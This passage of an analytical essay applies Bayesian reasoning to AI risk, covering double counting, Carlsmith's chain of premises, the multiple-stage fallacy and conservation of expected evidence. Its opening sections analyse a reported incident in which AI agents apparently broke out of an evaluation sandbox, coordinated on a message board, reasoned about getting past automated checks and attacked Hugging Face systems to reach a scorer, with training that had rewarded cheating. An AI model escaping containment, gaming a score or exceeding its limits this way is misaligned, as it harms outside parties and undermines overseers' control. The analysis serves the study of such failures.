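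Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer. It was the main motive for about 60, while roughly 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. Agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but ethical doubts rarely stopped them. One agent withdrew because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but very rarely about deceiving people.

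There are three common explanations, and each makes some of these facts more likely than others.

- **Misaligned goals.** The model has lasting goals of its own and used the test as an opportunity.
- **Misdirected training.** Training rewarded the model for cheating and for ignoring limits, so it pursued a score in the same way here.
- **Poor containment alone.** The model normally keeps to its limits, and the incident happened because an unusual task met a leaky environment.

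Poor containment clearly helped the agents get out, but it doesn't explain why they attacked anyone. The probability of the incident is the probability that agents try, multiplied by the probability that they succeed if they try. The probability of success is about the same whatever the model's motives, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratios.

OpenAI's technical report gives considerable evidence of misdirected training. In one training task, a model was rewarded for copying a hidden reference program that it was supposed to recreate. Over part of a training run, the research model probed forbidden infrastructure more often. Serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents also increased sharply.

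The pattern of tasks supports the same conclusion. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents with goals of their own would have had reason to break out whatever their task was. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because agents that solve their task stop working and so have less time to find the board.

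The details can reverse an update, as some rough likelihoods show. "Openly stated motives" here means that agents reason mostly about the scorer and rarely about deceiving people.

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the attack | Probability of the openly stated motives, given the attack | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned goals | 10% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4% |
| Misdirected training | 40% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 89% |
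| Poor containment alone | 50% | 0.02 | 0.6 | 7% |

Someone who had heard only that the attack happened should have raised her probability of misaligned goals from 10 to 19 percent. After reading about the motives, she should lower it to 4 percent. However, a model with hidden goals might not state them in its reasoning. If the probability that such a model would produce the same reasoning is 0.5 instead of 0.1, her final probability of misaligned goals should be 16 percent.

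The evidence about motives has other weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They noticed that it tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also had no time to check the classification of the 100 agents carefully.

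OpenAI later found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when models ran with the instructions and software used in its public products. This suggests that the tendency depends heavily on context, which is consistent with misdirected training. But a model with its own goals might also behave better if it took those instructions as a sign that it was being supervised, so test recognition complicates this result too.

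Misalignment can be probable even when misaligned goals are not, because the definition at the start of this section counts a model as misaligned if it ignores its limits to obtain a score, whatever its other goals. In the table, the combined probability of misaligned goals and misdirected training rises from 50 to 93 percent. How this affects the probability of catastrophe depends on whether developers can reliably correct such training. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the cheating methods it has observed, but it did not discover some of the cheating it had rewarded until after the attack.

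OpenAI describes the Hugging Face breach as an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. OpenAI also called the breach a "warning shot" in a statement quoted by *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, and one of the outside investigators uses the same phrase in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Similar incidents at three companies would be surprising if each required a rare coincidence, though those at Anthropic and Meta may have had different causes.

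### What developers disclose

The public learns about most tests and incidents only if a developer reports them, so the relevant likelihood is the probability of the report, which can differ greatly from the probability of the result. For example, a developer might run five independent tests, each of which a misaligned model would pass half the time, and publish only one pass. A misaligned model would have a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.5^5) of passing at least one of the five. A reader who knows how the developer chose the result should therefore lower their probability of misalignment from 20 percent to 19.5, rather than to 12. This example is extreme, since actual system cards include many failures, but readers seldom know what a card leaves out.

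Selective disclosure also makes the absence of reported incidents weaker evidence of good training. Suppose the probability of a serious incident within six months is 0.6 if a company's training rewards cheating and 0.1 if it doesn't. If companies disclose every incident, six months without a report favours training that doesn't reward cheating by a factor of 0.9 / 0.4, or 2.25. If they disclose one in five, the factor is 0.98 / 0.88, or about 1.1. A disclosed incident favours training that rewards cheating by a factor of 6 in both cases, provided that companies are equally likely to disclose an incident under either kind of training.

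The months before the attack were such a period of silence. By 26 May, agents at OpenAI had used a message board to help reach the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around that time. On 27 June, an alert led staff to another evaluation in which agents were misusing the same system, and they advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI first disclosed on 5 August how agents had used a message board in the attack. Anyone who took the silence that spring as a sign that agents were staying within their limits gave it too much weight.

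Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems. A company harmed by an incident can disclose it, but an incident that stays inside a developer's systems may have no outside witness. A lack of reported incidents is therefore better evidence that agents have not attacked outsiders than that they have not misbehaved in training.

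The outside investigation was also selective. Wijk and colleagues could cover only 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI's agreement with them excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, and whether agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They admit that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their findings.

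The case for misdirected training therefore rests largely on OpenAI's own account. That account is somewhat credible because a company concerned only with its reputation would be unlikely to volunteer that it had rewarded cheating. But OpenAI might still rather report a training fault, which it can promise to fix, than a model with goals of its own. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR wants outsiders to establish whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

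## Combining evidence without counting it twice

The same incident is described in OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, the outside investigation, and the news stories about both. Someone who raises her probability of an AI catastrophe by the same amount after reading each of them has updated on the attack several times. The later documents add details, such as the agents' motives, but each should change her probability only to the extent that it contains something she could not have expected from the earlier ones.

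The rule for two observations is

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H and E₁)

Her combined likelihood ratio is therefore the ratio for E₁ multiplied by the ratio for E₂ given E₁. She can use the ordinary ratio for E₂ only if the two observations are conditionally independent under each hypothesis.

Suppose a forecaster gives fast AI progress a 2 percent probability, then makes ten observations that are each 1.5 times as likely if progress is fast as if it is not. If the observations are conditionally independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 1.5^10, or about 58, and her probability rises to 54 percent. If all ten restate one fact, the combined ratio is 1.5 and her probability rises only to 3 percent.

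Observations can be related and still meet the condition. When a coin has an unknown bias, one head makes another more likely because it suggests that the coin favours heads. But given a particular bias, the flips are independent, so we can multiply the ratios.

Dependence can also make evidence stronger. Suppose two companies' models each have a 50 percent chance of failing a safety test. Under one hypothesis they share a training flaw, so both fail or both pass, and under the other their results are unrelated. One failure alone doesn't favour either hypothesis. Two failures favour the shared flaw by 2 to 1, because they have a probability of 50 percent if the models share the flaw and 25 percent if they don't.

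### One surprise and many papers

Max H applies this rule to AI in *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*. His example involves reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. If a theory did not lead people to expect GPT-4, or to expect RLHF to control such models so well, it should lose probability when RLHF works.

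Researchers then found that other techniques also work. LoRA adjusts a model with little compute by training a small set of added weights, and activation engineering changes a model's internal activity while it runs. Almost any theory should predict that these techniques will work on a model that RLHF can already control, so their success adds hardly any evidence against the theory.

For example, suppose RLHF had a 10 percent chance of working under the theory and a 50 percent chance under a rival. Once RLHF has worked, someone who began with even odds should give the rival 83 percent. If, given that success, each later technique has a 90 percent chance of working under both theories, she should stay at 83 percent however many papers report that one works. If she instead counts LoRA and activation engineering as two more likelihood ratios of 5, she will end above 99 percent.

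According to Max H, the rival theory gains little even if it specifically predicted activation engineering, unless some other plausible theory predicted that the technique would fail where RLHF had worked. But defenders of the theory that made RLHF's success seem unlikely can't dismiss all later evidence this way. If they respond to RLHF by predicting that control will break down in the next generation of models, successful control of that generation is new evidence against their theory.

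People seldom write these ratios down, which makes repetition hard to notice. Someone may remember many small updates that all seemed to go in the same direction, and become very confident without realising that she had the same reaction each time. Max H suggests multiplying the ratios as a check. If the product is enormous but no single observation seemed revealing, the numbers are probably wrong.

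### Benchmarks that rise together

Developers usually publish a new model's scores on many benchmarks at once. These scores depend partly on a general ability that helps with all the tests, so a model that beats expectations on one will often beat them on the others.

The table shows how much this matters for ten scores that each favour fast progress by a factor of 1.5 on their own, starting again from a probability of 2 percent. It assumes that the scores are normally distributed and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. Under those assumptions, n equally good scores provide as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones.

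| Correlation | Equivalent number of independent scores | Combined likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 58 | 54% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3% |

Even a modest correlation removes most of the evidence. At 0.5, a thousand benchmarks would be worth less than two independent ones.

Benchmarks provide overlapping evidence when the differences between their scores and a hypothesis's predictions are correlated, meaning that models that do unexpectedly well on one test also do unexpectedly well on the rest. In that case, an eleventh coding benchmark adds very little, and a test of something quite different, such as handling physical objects, could add much more. A chart on which every benchmark rises over the years does not show this correlation, because unrelated abilities would also rise together if each were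 improving.

### Experts with shared sources

Opinions can overlap as much as benchmark scores. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* draws on a search of forum archives that found eleven models with explicit probabilities for the steps to an AI catastrophe. One was in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The other ten were in reviews of that report and put new numbers into much the same model, so if Carlsmith's model omits a route to catastrophe, all eleven estimates omit it.

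Experts may also hold similar views because of who becomes an expert. Bates surveyed 42 people, of whom 14 called themselves at least marginally expert. The experts' direct estimates of the probability that an out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe, if someone builds AGI, averaged 39 percent. The whole group's averaged 23 percent, which implies about 15 percent for the other 28. Bates suggests that only people who find AI very worrying take the time to become experts on its risks.

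To illustrate how strong this selection can be, suppose 20 percent of people find the arguments for AI risk convincing on first hearing, and 10 percent of them enter the field, compared with 1 percent of everyone else. Then about 71 percent of the field will be convinced, whether or not the arguments are sound. An outsider who learns that most specialists are worried should therefore update less than she would if they had entered the field for unrelated reasons. She should still update somewhat, because studying the subject may have persuaded some of them.

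Carlsmith sees this problem in his own case. The people he talks to most about AI risk are "heavily selected" for concern about it, and so is he. He expects this to distort his judgment in ways that are hard to correct. Asking such people for their reasons is more useful than counting how many are worried, since a new argument can be evidence even when one more expert's concern is not.

### Carlsmith's six premises

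A chain of premises follows the same rule as a series of observations. The probability that A, B and C are all true is P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B), so each factor after the first is the probability of a premise given that the earlier ones are true.

Carlsmith estimates the probability that what he calls APS systems (for "advanced, planning, strategically aware") will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make plans in pursuit of objectives and understand what they could gain from power over people.

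| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
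| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 percent, a figure he later raised. He explains each number. For example, he gives premise 2 only 80 percent because collections of specialised systems might do most of the work people want from AI. He doubts premise 4 mainly because smaller failures should give people warning, and because companies and governments have strong incentives to avoid mistakes costing trillions of dollars.

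The conditions matter for premise 5, for example, because by that point in the chain people have deployed dangerous systems and failed to prevent enormous damage. Someone who pictures today's world when estimating premise 5 may be picturing a more careful society than the one her chain describes.

Suppose society is equally likely to be careful or careless. The damage in premise 4 has a 40 percent chance of happening in a careful society and a 90 percent chance in a careless one, which averages to Carlsmith's 65 percent. If it happens, disempowerment has a 10 percent chance of following in a careful society and a 70 percent chance in a careless one, which averages to his 40 percent. But if premise 4 is true, the chance that society is careless rises from 50 percent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or 69 percent. The probability of premise 5 should therefore be 52 percent, and the final product should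 be 6.6 percent.

Carlsmith may already have allowed for this, since he writes that things would be "looking dire" by that stage. Conditioning can also lower a probability. A trillion-dollar disaster might frighten governments into acting, which would make premise 5 less likely than it looks today.

He warns that people may treat premises as less correlated than they are, that adding premises tends to lower the final probability, and that the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For instance, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two to the estimate for such cases.

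As a check, he also gives a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again comes to about 5 percent. He tried to make his probabilities consistent across the versions, so the second result is not separate evidence for the figure.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

The same method can produce very low probabilities in forecasts of AI timelines. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) multiplies ten conditional probabilities to estimate the chance of transformative AGI by that year. The AI must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and exist at scale.

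| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself does not derail it | 90% |
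| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The product of the ten probabilities is 0.4 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying that many probabilities is almost bound to give a low number. They defend their estimate by arguing that the steps are too general to exclude other routes and that each probability really is conditional on the earlier steps. For example, they assume that a world on its way to AGI builds chip factories much faster than today's world does, but also runs a higher risk of war because rival countries would feel threatened.

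Allyn-Feuer and Sanders may still count the risk of war twice in their chain. They expect that an invasion of Taiwan would shut down most of the world's production of AI chips. Suppose the chance of war is 30 percent, and the chance that chip production grows enough is 60 percent without a war and 13 percent with one. The overall chance of enough growth is then 46 percent, as in the table. But if production has grown that much, the chance that war was avoided is 91 percent (0.42 / 0.46) instead of 70. Using 91 percent raises the final product to 0.52 percent. They note that conditioning in another order might make more sense for some steps, and that they do not explore this.

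Events since 2023 have tested the first step most directly. The growth in the time horizons METR measures and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are inconclusive evidence that the necessary algorithms are within reach. They are also some evidence about learning speed, but mainly for tasks that software can score, which a model can practise many times in parallel. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were more worried about skills that people learn over years from slow feedback.

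The cost step, which has the lowest probability, remains untested because there is no AGI whose hourly cost we could measure. We can learn little about robots from tests on software tasks. Counting new chip factories would not settle the production step, since its largest uncertainty is how many chips AGI will need.

Regulation, war, pandemics and depressions have not derailed AI development so far, but only about three and a half of the 20 years have passed. If the combined danger from the last five steps were spread evenly over the period, the chance of getting this far without being derailed would have been 84 percent. Accounting for the progress so far raises the 0.4 percent estimate only to about 0.47 percent. The increase should be even smaller if the danger grows as AGI approaches, as they expect.

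Complete success on the first two steps would raise the product from 0.4 percent to only 1.7 percent if the other numbers stayed the same. But they should probably change too, because if researchers found the algorithms sooner than expected, AGI might also need less computation than expected, which would make the cost step more likely. Raising that step from 16 to 40 percent would bring the product to 4.2 percent. A person who changes only the steps that events have tested is treating the steps as independent.

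### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* presents a standard objection to chains like these. Its example is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each 50 percent, and arrived at about 2 percent. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave 74 percent.

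Yudkowsky attributes such results to three errors. People don't update enough when they imagine the earlier stages succeeding. They overlook other routes to the outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. For example, a person who never gives any stage more than 80 percent can't give a ten-stage event more than 11 percent.

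Trump's nomination is weaker evidence against Silver's original forecast than it may seem, since events with a 2 percent chance do happen. Yudkowsky accepts that a low starting probability might have been reasonable. Replacing only Silver's combined probability for the last two stages with the markets' 74 percent would have raised his forecast to 4.6 percent.

Yudkowsky also criticized Kaufman's calculation of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and knew of no other significant route to revival. He agreed that it is very hard to imagine the earlier steps as true, and that people should therefore take such predictions less seriously. But he thought working through the steps is better than guessing at the whole,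 because it forces people to consider what could go wrong.

Kaufman's best evidence comes from business, where companies often estimate how many people will complete a process, such as a purchase, by multiplying the rates for each step. He reports that this works much better than estimating the total directly. However, a company can get correct conditional probabilities by counting how many people who reached one step went on to the next, so nobody has to imagine them. Nobody has such counts for the steps to an AI catastrophe.

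A recent dispute shows how much an omitted route can matter. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog estimated the risk from misaligned AI in five stages, multiplying a 90 percent chance that people build superintelligent agents by four chances that a safeguard fails:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6 percent

The four safeguards are that ordinary training produces aligned AI, that better methods succeed if it doesn't, that people shut AI down after a near miss, and that AI proves unable to overpower humanity. The blogger said he had conditioned each number on the earlier safeguards failing. He also pointed out that people make the opposite mistake, accepting an argument without multiplying the chances that its steps are wrong.

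The reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, lists routes that these stages leave out. People could deliberately misuse an aligned system, or humanity could gradually lose its influence. The blogger separately gives misuse an 8 percent chance, and adding that alone brings the total to about 10 percent. The conditional probabilities are also doubtful. If ordinary training fails, alignment is probably harder than the blogger thought, so he should be less confident that better methods will work. Reducing their chance of success from 70 to 50 percent raises his original estimate from 2.6 to 4.3 percent.

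Dividing an outcome into stages can also make catastrophe look likely. The same reply gives the example of someone who assigns humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next 100 years, because 99 percent sounds modest, and so ends up with a 63 percent chance of extinction. Survival requires getting through every year, and a long chain lowers the probability of whatever outcome requires every step.

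Bates's survey allows a rough test, because respondents gave probabilities for six steps as well as a direct estimate of the result. Multiplying the average answers for each step gives 18.7 percent, compared with an average direct estimate of 23.2 percent. For the experts, the figures are 29.6 and 39.1 percent. Both products are lower than the direct estimates, as the objection predicts, but only by about a fifth to a quarter. The experts differed from the whole group mainly on whether a misaligned AGI would grow powerful enough to disempower humanity, which they gave 76 percent and the whole group gave 57 percent. Their answers to the other steps were fairly close.

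### When the probabilities are themselves uncertain

Carlsmith also tried low and high estimates for his premises, and the product ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. Bates argues that people reason badly about this kind of uncertainty because they expect low and high estimates to cancel out. Multiplying four steps at 60 percent by one at 10 percent gives about 1.3 percent, and a sixth step at 100 percent can't raise that number.

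To measure the effect, Bates randomly drew one respondent's answer for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3 percent, and about one in 20 were 50 percent or more. Bates's headline figure for the risk is the geometric mean, 1.6 percent. A simple average of the simulations is much higher, perhaps around 15 percent.

A smaller example shows why the two averages differ. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and the probability of each step is independently equally likely to be 10 percent or 90 percent.

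| Number of 90 percent steps | Chance of this case | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3/8 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 3/8 | 8.1% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 72.9% |

The risk is below 1 percent in half of the cases. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a risk of 3.2 percent, which fairly describes a typical case. But the mean risk is 12.5 percent, and nearly three quarters of that comes from the one case in eight where every step is likely.

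Someone who must act without knowing which case she is in needs the mean. Out of 1,000 worlds with these chances, about 125 would end in catastrophe, not the 32 implied by 3.2 percent. The safety measure in the earlier example halves the probability of a catastrophe costing 1,000 units, so she should pay up to 62.5 units for it. If she used 3.2 percent instead, she would pay at most 16.

The geometric mean is better suited to combining several people's forecasts of the same event, where it limits the influence of one extreme answer. Bates's simulations are hard to interpret because Bates draws from people's opinions but treats the draws as possible worlds with different levels of risk.

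The full range of outcomes is still useful to someone who can find out more before acting. In the example, learning that at least one step has a 10 percent probability would reduce the risk to at most 8.1 percent. Bates therefore recommends spending much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or low-risk world, and suggests starting with whether people could contain a misaligned AI.

Bates also acknowledges that the method is very sensitive to correlation between the steps. If a single unknown fact makes all three steps in the example 10 percent likely or all three 90 percent likely, the mean risk is 36.5 percent instead of 12.5. The steps in AI risk could be correlated in a similar way. For instance, sudden jumps in capabilities may make it harder both to align a system and to contain it afterwards. Drawing each step's probability separately understates the mean risk whenever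 the same facts make several steps more likely.

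## How beliefs should move over time

A person's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Under this rule, her probability can still be more likely to rise than to fall. Some people in the AI debate treat any steady climb as a sign of error, arguing that if she can tell she will be more worried next year, she should be that worried now. Counting the same evidence repeatedly does make a probability climb year after year, but a probability can also climb without breaking the rule.

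### Today's probability is an average

Suppose a person will soon learn whether E is true. She can split H into the case where E is true and the case where it is false, so

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

The right-hand side is the average of the two probabilities she might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If E would raise her probability of H, then not-E must lower it. Yudkowsky named the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* and illustrates it with the witch trials. Accusers took a woman's flight as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they concluded that the devil had detained her, but fleeing and staying can't both be evidence of guilt.

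Carlsmith applied the rule to AI in a 2023 essay, when GPT-6 was still hypothetical. He imagined someone who is 80 percent sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", whatever that means to her. She would put the probability of doom at 50 percent if it is and 10 percent if it isn't. Her probability today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

A good Bayesian can sometimes predict the direction of her next update, but the average change she expects must be zero. People who say she can never predict the direction have misread this rule. For example, a forecaster whose probability is now 42 percent might see an 80 percent chance that it will rise to 50 percent and a 20 percent chance that it will fall to 10 percent. She can't move to 50 percent in advance, because the unlikely 32-point fall offsets the likely 8-point rise (0.2 × 32 = 0.8 × 8).

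Someone who held these numbers and now considers GPT-6 Astra scary smart should put the probability of doom at 50 percent, unless she has learned something else relevant to it.

Carlsmith worries about people who would not have said 42 percent. Asked about a distant GPT-6, a person may find it too abstract to be frightening, and give doom 20 percent if the model is scary smart and 10 percent if not, which averages to 18. When she meets the model, she is frightened and says 50. A bookmaker could exploit this. She would agree today to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if doom happens, with the sale going through only if GPT-6 is scary smart, because she expects to value the ticket at $20. Once the model is out she values it at $50 and has to sell it for $30. (Nobody could collect on such a ticket, but the inconsistency is the same.)

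If she trusts her later judgment, she should say 42 percent now. She doesn't always have to trust it. Someone afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on board, but that is no reason to raise their estimate before the flight. The rule applies to beliefs she expects to reach by responding correctly to evidence. Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self, who will have seen more, and would also defer to that self if it turned out to be calmer.

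### How far a probability can rise or fall

The rule limits how likely a person can think it is that she will become much more worried. Suppose her probability today is p, and she thinks there is a chance c that it will be at least x times as high on a given later date. Even if her probability is zero in every other case, its average on that date is at least c × xp. The average must equal p, so c can be at most 1/x (Markov's inequality).

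Ville's inequality says that the same limit holds for the chance that her probability *ever* reaches x times p. To see why, suppose she freezes her probability the first time it gets that high. This doesn't change its average, because her later probabilities would have averaged out to the frozen value anyway. The argument for a single date then applies to the frozen value.

When the probability of H falls from p to q, the probability of not-H rises from 1 − p to 1 − q, so the chance of H ever falling that far is at most (1 − p)/(1 − q).

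| Probability today | Later probability | Highest chance of ever getting there |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 10% | 5% | 95% |
| 99% | 50% | 2% |

A reader of Carlsmith's essay thought he had found an exception in a person at 10 percent who has a 60 percent chance of falling to 5 percent, since that is a more than 50 percent chance of halving. But the person would also have a 40 percent chance of rising to 17.5 percent, which keeps the average at 10. The reader was right that 1/x doesn't limit falls, but the correct limit on the chance of this fall is 95 percent, and his case is well within it. The limit only becomes strict for falls from a very high probability. Someone who is 99 percent sure of catastrophe, as Yampolskiy is, should be at least 98 percent sure that their estimate will never drop to 50 percent.

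Carlsmith's main target was the opposite extreme. The philosopher David Thorstad had put the probability of doom at one in five million, and later called even that too generous. Someone with this estimate should think there is at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that she will ever raise it to 1 percent. If a new model's abilities lead her to do so, she must have considered such abilities extremely unlikely beforehand. If she had considered them more likely than not, her probability of doom given those abilities had to be below one in 2.5 million, so seeing them can't justify 1 percent. Thorstad can avoid this constraint because he also doubts that estimating AI risk makes good methodological sense, and someone who doesn't take her number seriously as a probability isn't bound by what it implies.

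The same arithmetic applies to people who are waiting for a particular signal. Someone might keep her estimate of the risk below 0.1 percent until a leading scientific journal publishes the case for AI risk. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance of that, and that it would raise her estimate above 1 percent, her estimate should already be above 0.1 percent.

### When the earlier number was wrong

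Carlsmith found a mistake of this kind in his own report. He multiplied the probabilities of six premises to get a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070, and he had given a 65 percent chance to people being able to build the advanced systems in question. Dividing 5 by 65 gives a 7.7 percent chance of catastrophe if such systems can be built. He was therefore predicting that, once they could be, he would on average be about 92 percent confident that humanity would avoid catastrophe. But when he pictured machines that surpass people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon raised his 5 percent estimate to above 10 percent.

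By the limit above, Carlsmith should have given this doubling at most a 50 percent chance in advance. He considers that he may have received enough worrying evidence between the two estimates, but also that the 5 percent may have been wrong. If it was wrong, the change was a correction rather than an update, and the limits don't apply. They assume a starting probability that already reflected everything the person knew. Someone who discovers that theirs did not should change it, even if the size of the change makes them look inconsistent. Carlsmith thinks it is better to say "oops" than to keep a new estimate too low to stay consistent with an old, dismissive one.

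This also makes the limits less useful for judging other people's updates. A large jump shows that someone made an error or that something surprising happened, but an outsider often can't tell which, or whether the error was in the old number or the new one.

### Growing more worried about an unlikely danger

A person should usually expect to become more confident in what she already thinks is true. In January 2022, forecasters on Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron a 60 percent chance of re-election as president of France. Lewis (2023) points out in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that someone who agreed should also have expected the next piece of news to favour Macron. She might go to 63 percent if it did and 54 percent if it didn't, which averages to 60 if good news is twice as likely as bad. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks doom is unlikely should generally expect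 to feel safer as the years pass.

Carlsmith describes an exception, which he credits to Katja Grace. A person in a boat on a river is 80 percent sure there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. A waterfall has a 10 percent chance of being big enough to kill her, so her probability of dying is 8 percent. She will probably see no sign after the first mile, and her probability of dying will then rise to 10 percent. She should expect to become more worried about something she is 92 percent sure won't happen, because she will learn whether there is a waterfall before she can learn how big it is.

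Some views of AI have this structure. Someone might give AGI by 2070 a 70 percent chance and think it would bring a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. Her overall probability of catastrophe is then 3.5 percent, ignoring catastrophes without AGI. As AGI gets closer on schedule, her estimate should rise towards 5 percent, then fall if things go well. AGI's arrival alone can't raise it above 5 percent. If she reaches 50 percent as AGI arrives on schedule, either she has learned something new about how dangerous it is or her 5 percent was never a real estimate.

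The example also assumes that she can't hear the waterfall from upstream. Carlsmith expects at least some early clues about whether advanced AI is dangerous, and the tests and incidents of 2026 are arguably such clues. A sceptic who treats them as informative can't attribute all of her growing worry to AGI getting closer.

### "Just update all the way"

Lewis quotes a Facebook post in which Yudkowsky says a slightly better Bayesian watches other people "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" that she had jumped ahead of years before. Her own beliefs could then follow a random walk. People on rationality forums therefore often advise anyone who notices a trend in their own beliefs to jump to where it leads.

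*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* gives a counterexample. Suppose an AI apocalypse will happen in 20 years unless someone solves alignment first, and each year brings a 5 percent chance of a solution. The probability of the apocalypse is then 0.95^20, or 36 percent. After ten years without a solution it is 60 percent, and after 19 years it is 95 percent. It rises every year until someone finds a solution, when it drops to zero. A person who saw the trend early and jumped to 100 percent would be wrong 64 percent of the time.

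Questions with a deadline routinely produce such trends, usually downwards. For example, the probability that a head of state dies before the end of the year falls a little each day that he lives, so forecasters are right to lower it each week.

Jumping ahead is sometimes right. If a person believed AI was safe for one specific reason, and that reason turns out to be false, she should give up her confidence at once rather than a few points at a time. But a commenter under the same essay points out that she may already have raised her estimate of the risk too far, by counting the same evidence again each time another acquaintance announces a new belief. In that case, she should lower her estimate instead of extrapolating.

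Being ahead of the crowd isn't proof of skill either. Lewis supposes that a well-calibrated crowd gives each of ten events a 90 percent chance, while one forecaster gives each 99 percent. Nine of the events happen. On those nine questions the crowd moves towards her forecast, so she appears to have seen it coming. But her Brier score, which measures the squared distance between forecasts and outcomes, is worse than the crowd's (0.196 against 0.180, where lower is better). Compared with the crowd, she lost more on the one miss than she gained on the nine successes.

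Repeated swings are harder to justify than a trend. If someone keeps going from 20 percent to 30 and back, the limits above give each rise at most a two-thirds chance and each fall at most a seven-eighths chance, so ten round trips in a row have at most a 0.5 percent chance. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa uses the fact that, for someone who eventually learns the truth, the squares of all their changes should add up on average to p(1 − p), where p is their starting probability. If they start at 50 percent, that average corresponds to 2,500 changes of one point, or nearly five a week for ten years, but only 100 changes of five points.

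Another participant objected that the evidence might not arrive this way. If the whole 50 percent comes from a disaster that could strike without warning at any time in the next ten years, her probability would fall by about 0.1 percentage points in an average week until the disaster came or the decade ended. Both patterns satisfy the rule, so how often a person should update on AI risk depends on what evidence she expects. Carlsmith reports that his own worry swings widely from day to day, and he relays Grace's suggestion that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once. If that is the cause, the average of several days' numbers is probably a better estimate than the latest one.

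### What drift in published dates shows

Published forecasts for AGI have moved a great deal. Portfolio gives the medians from AI Impacts' four surveys of researchers for high-level machine intelligence.

| Survey | Year with a 50 percent chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
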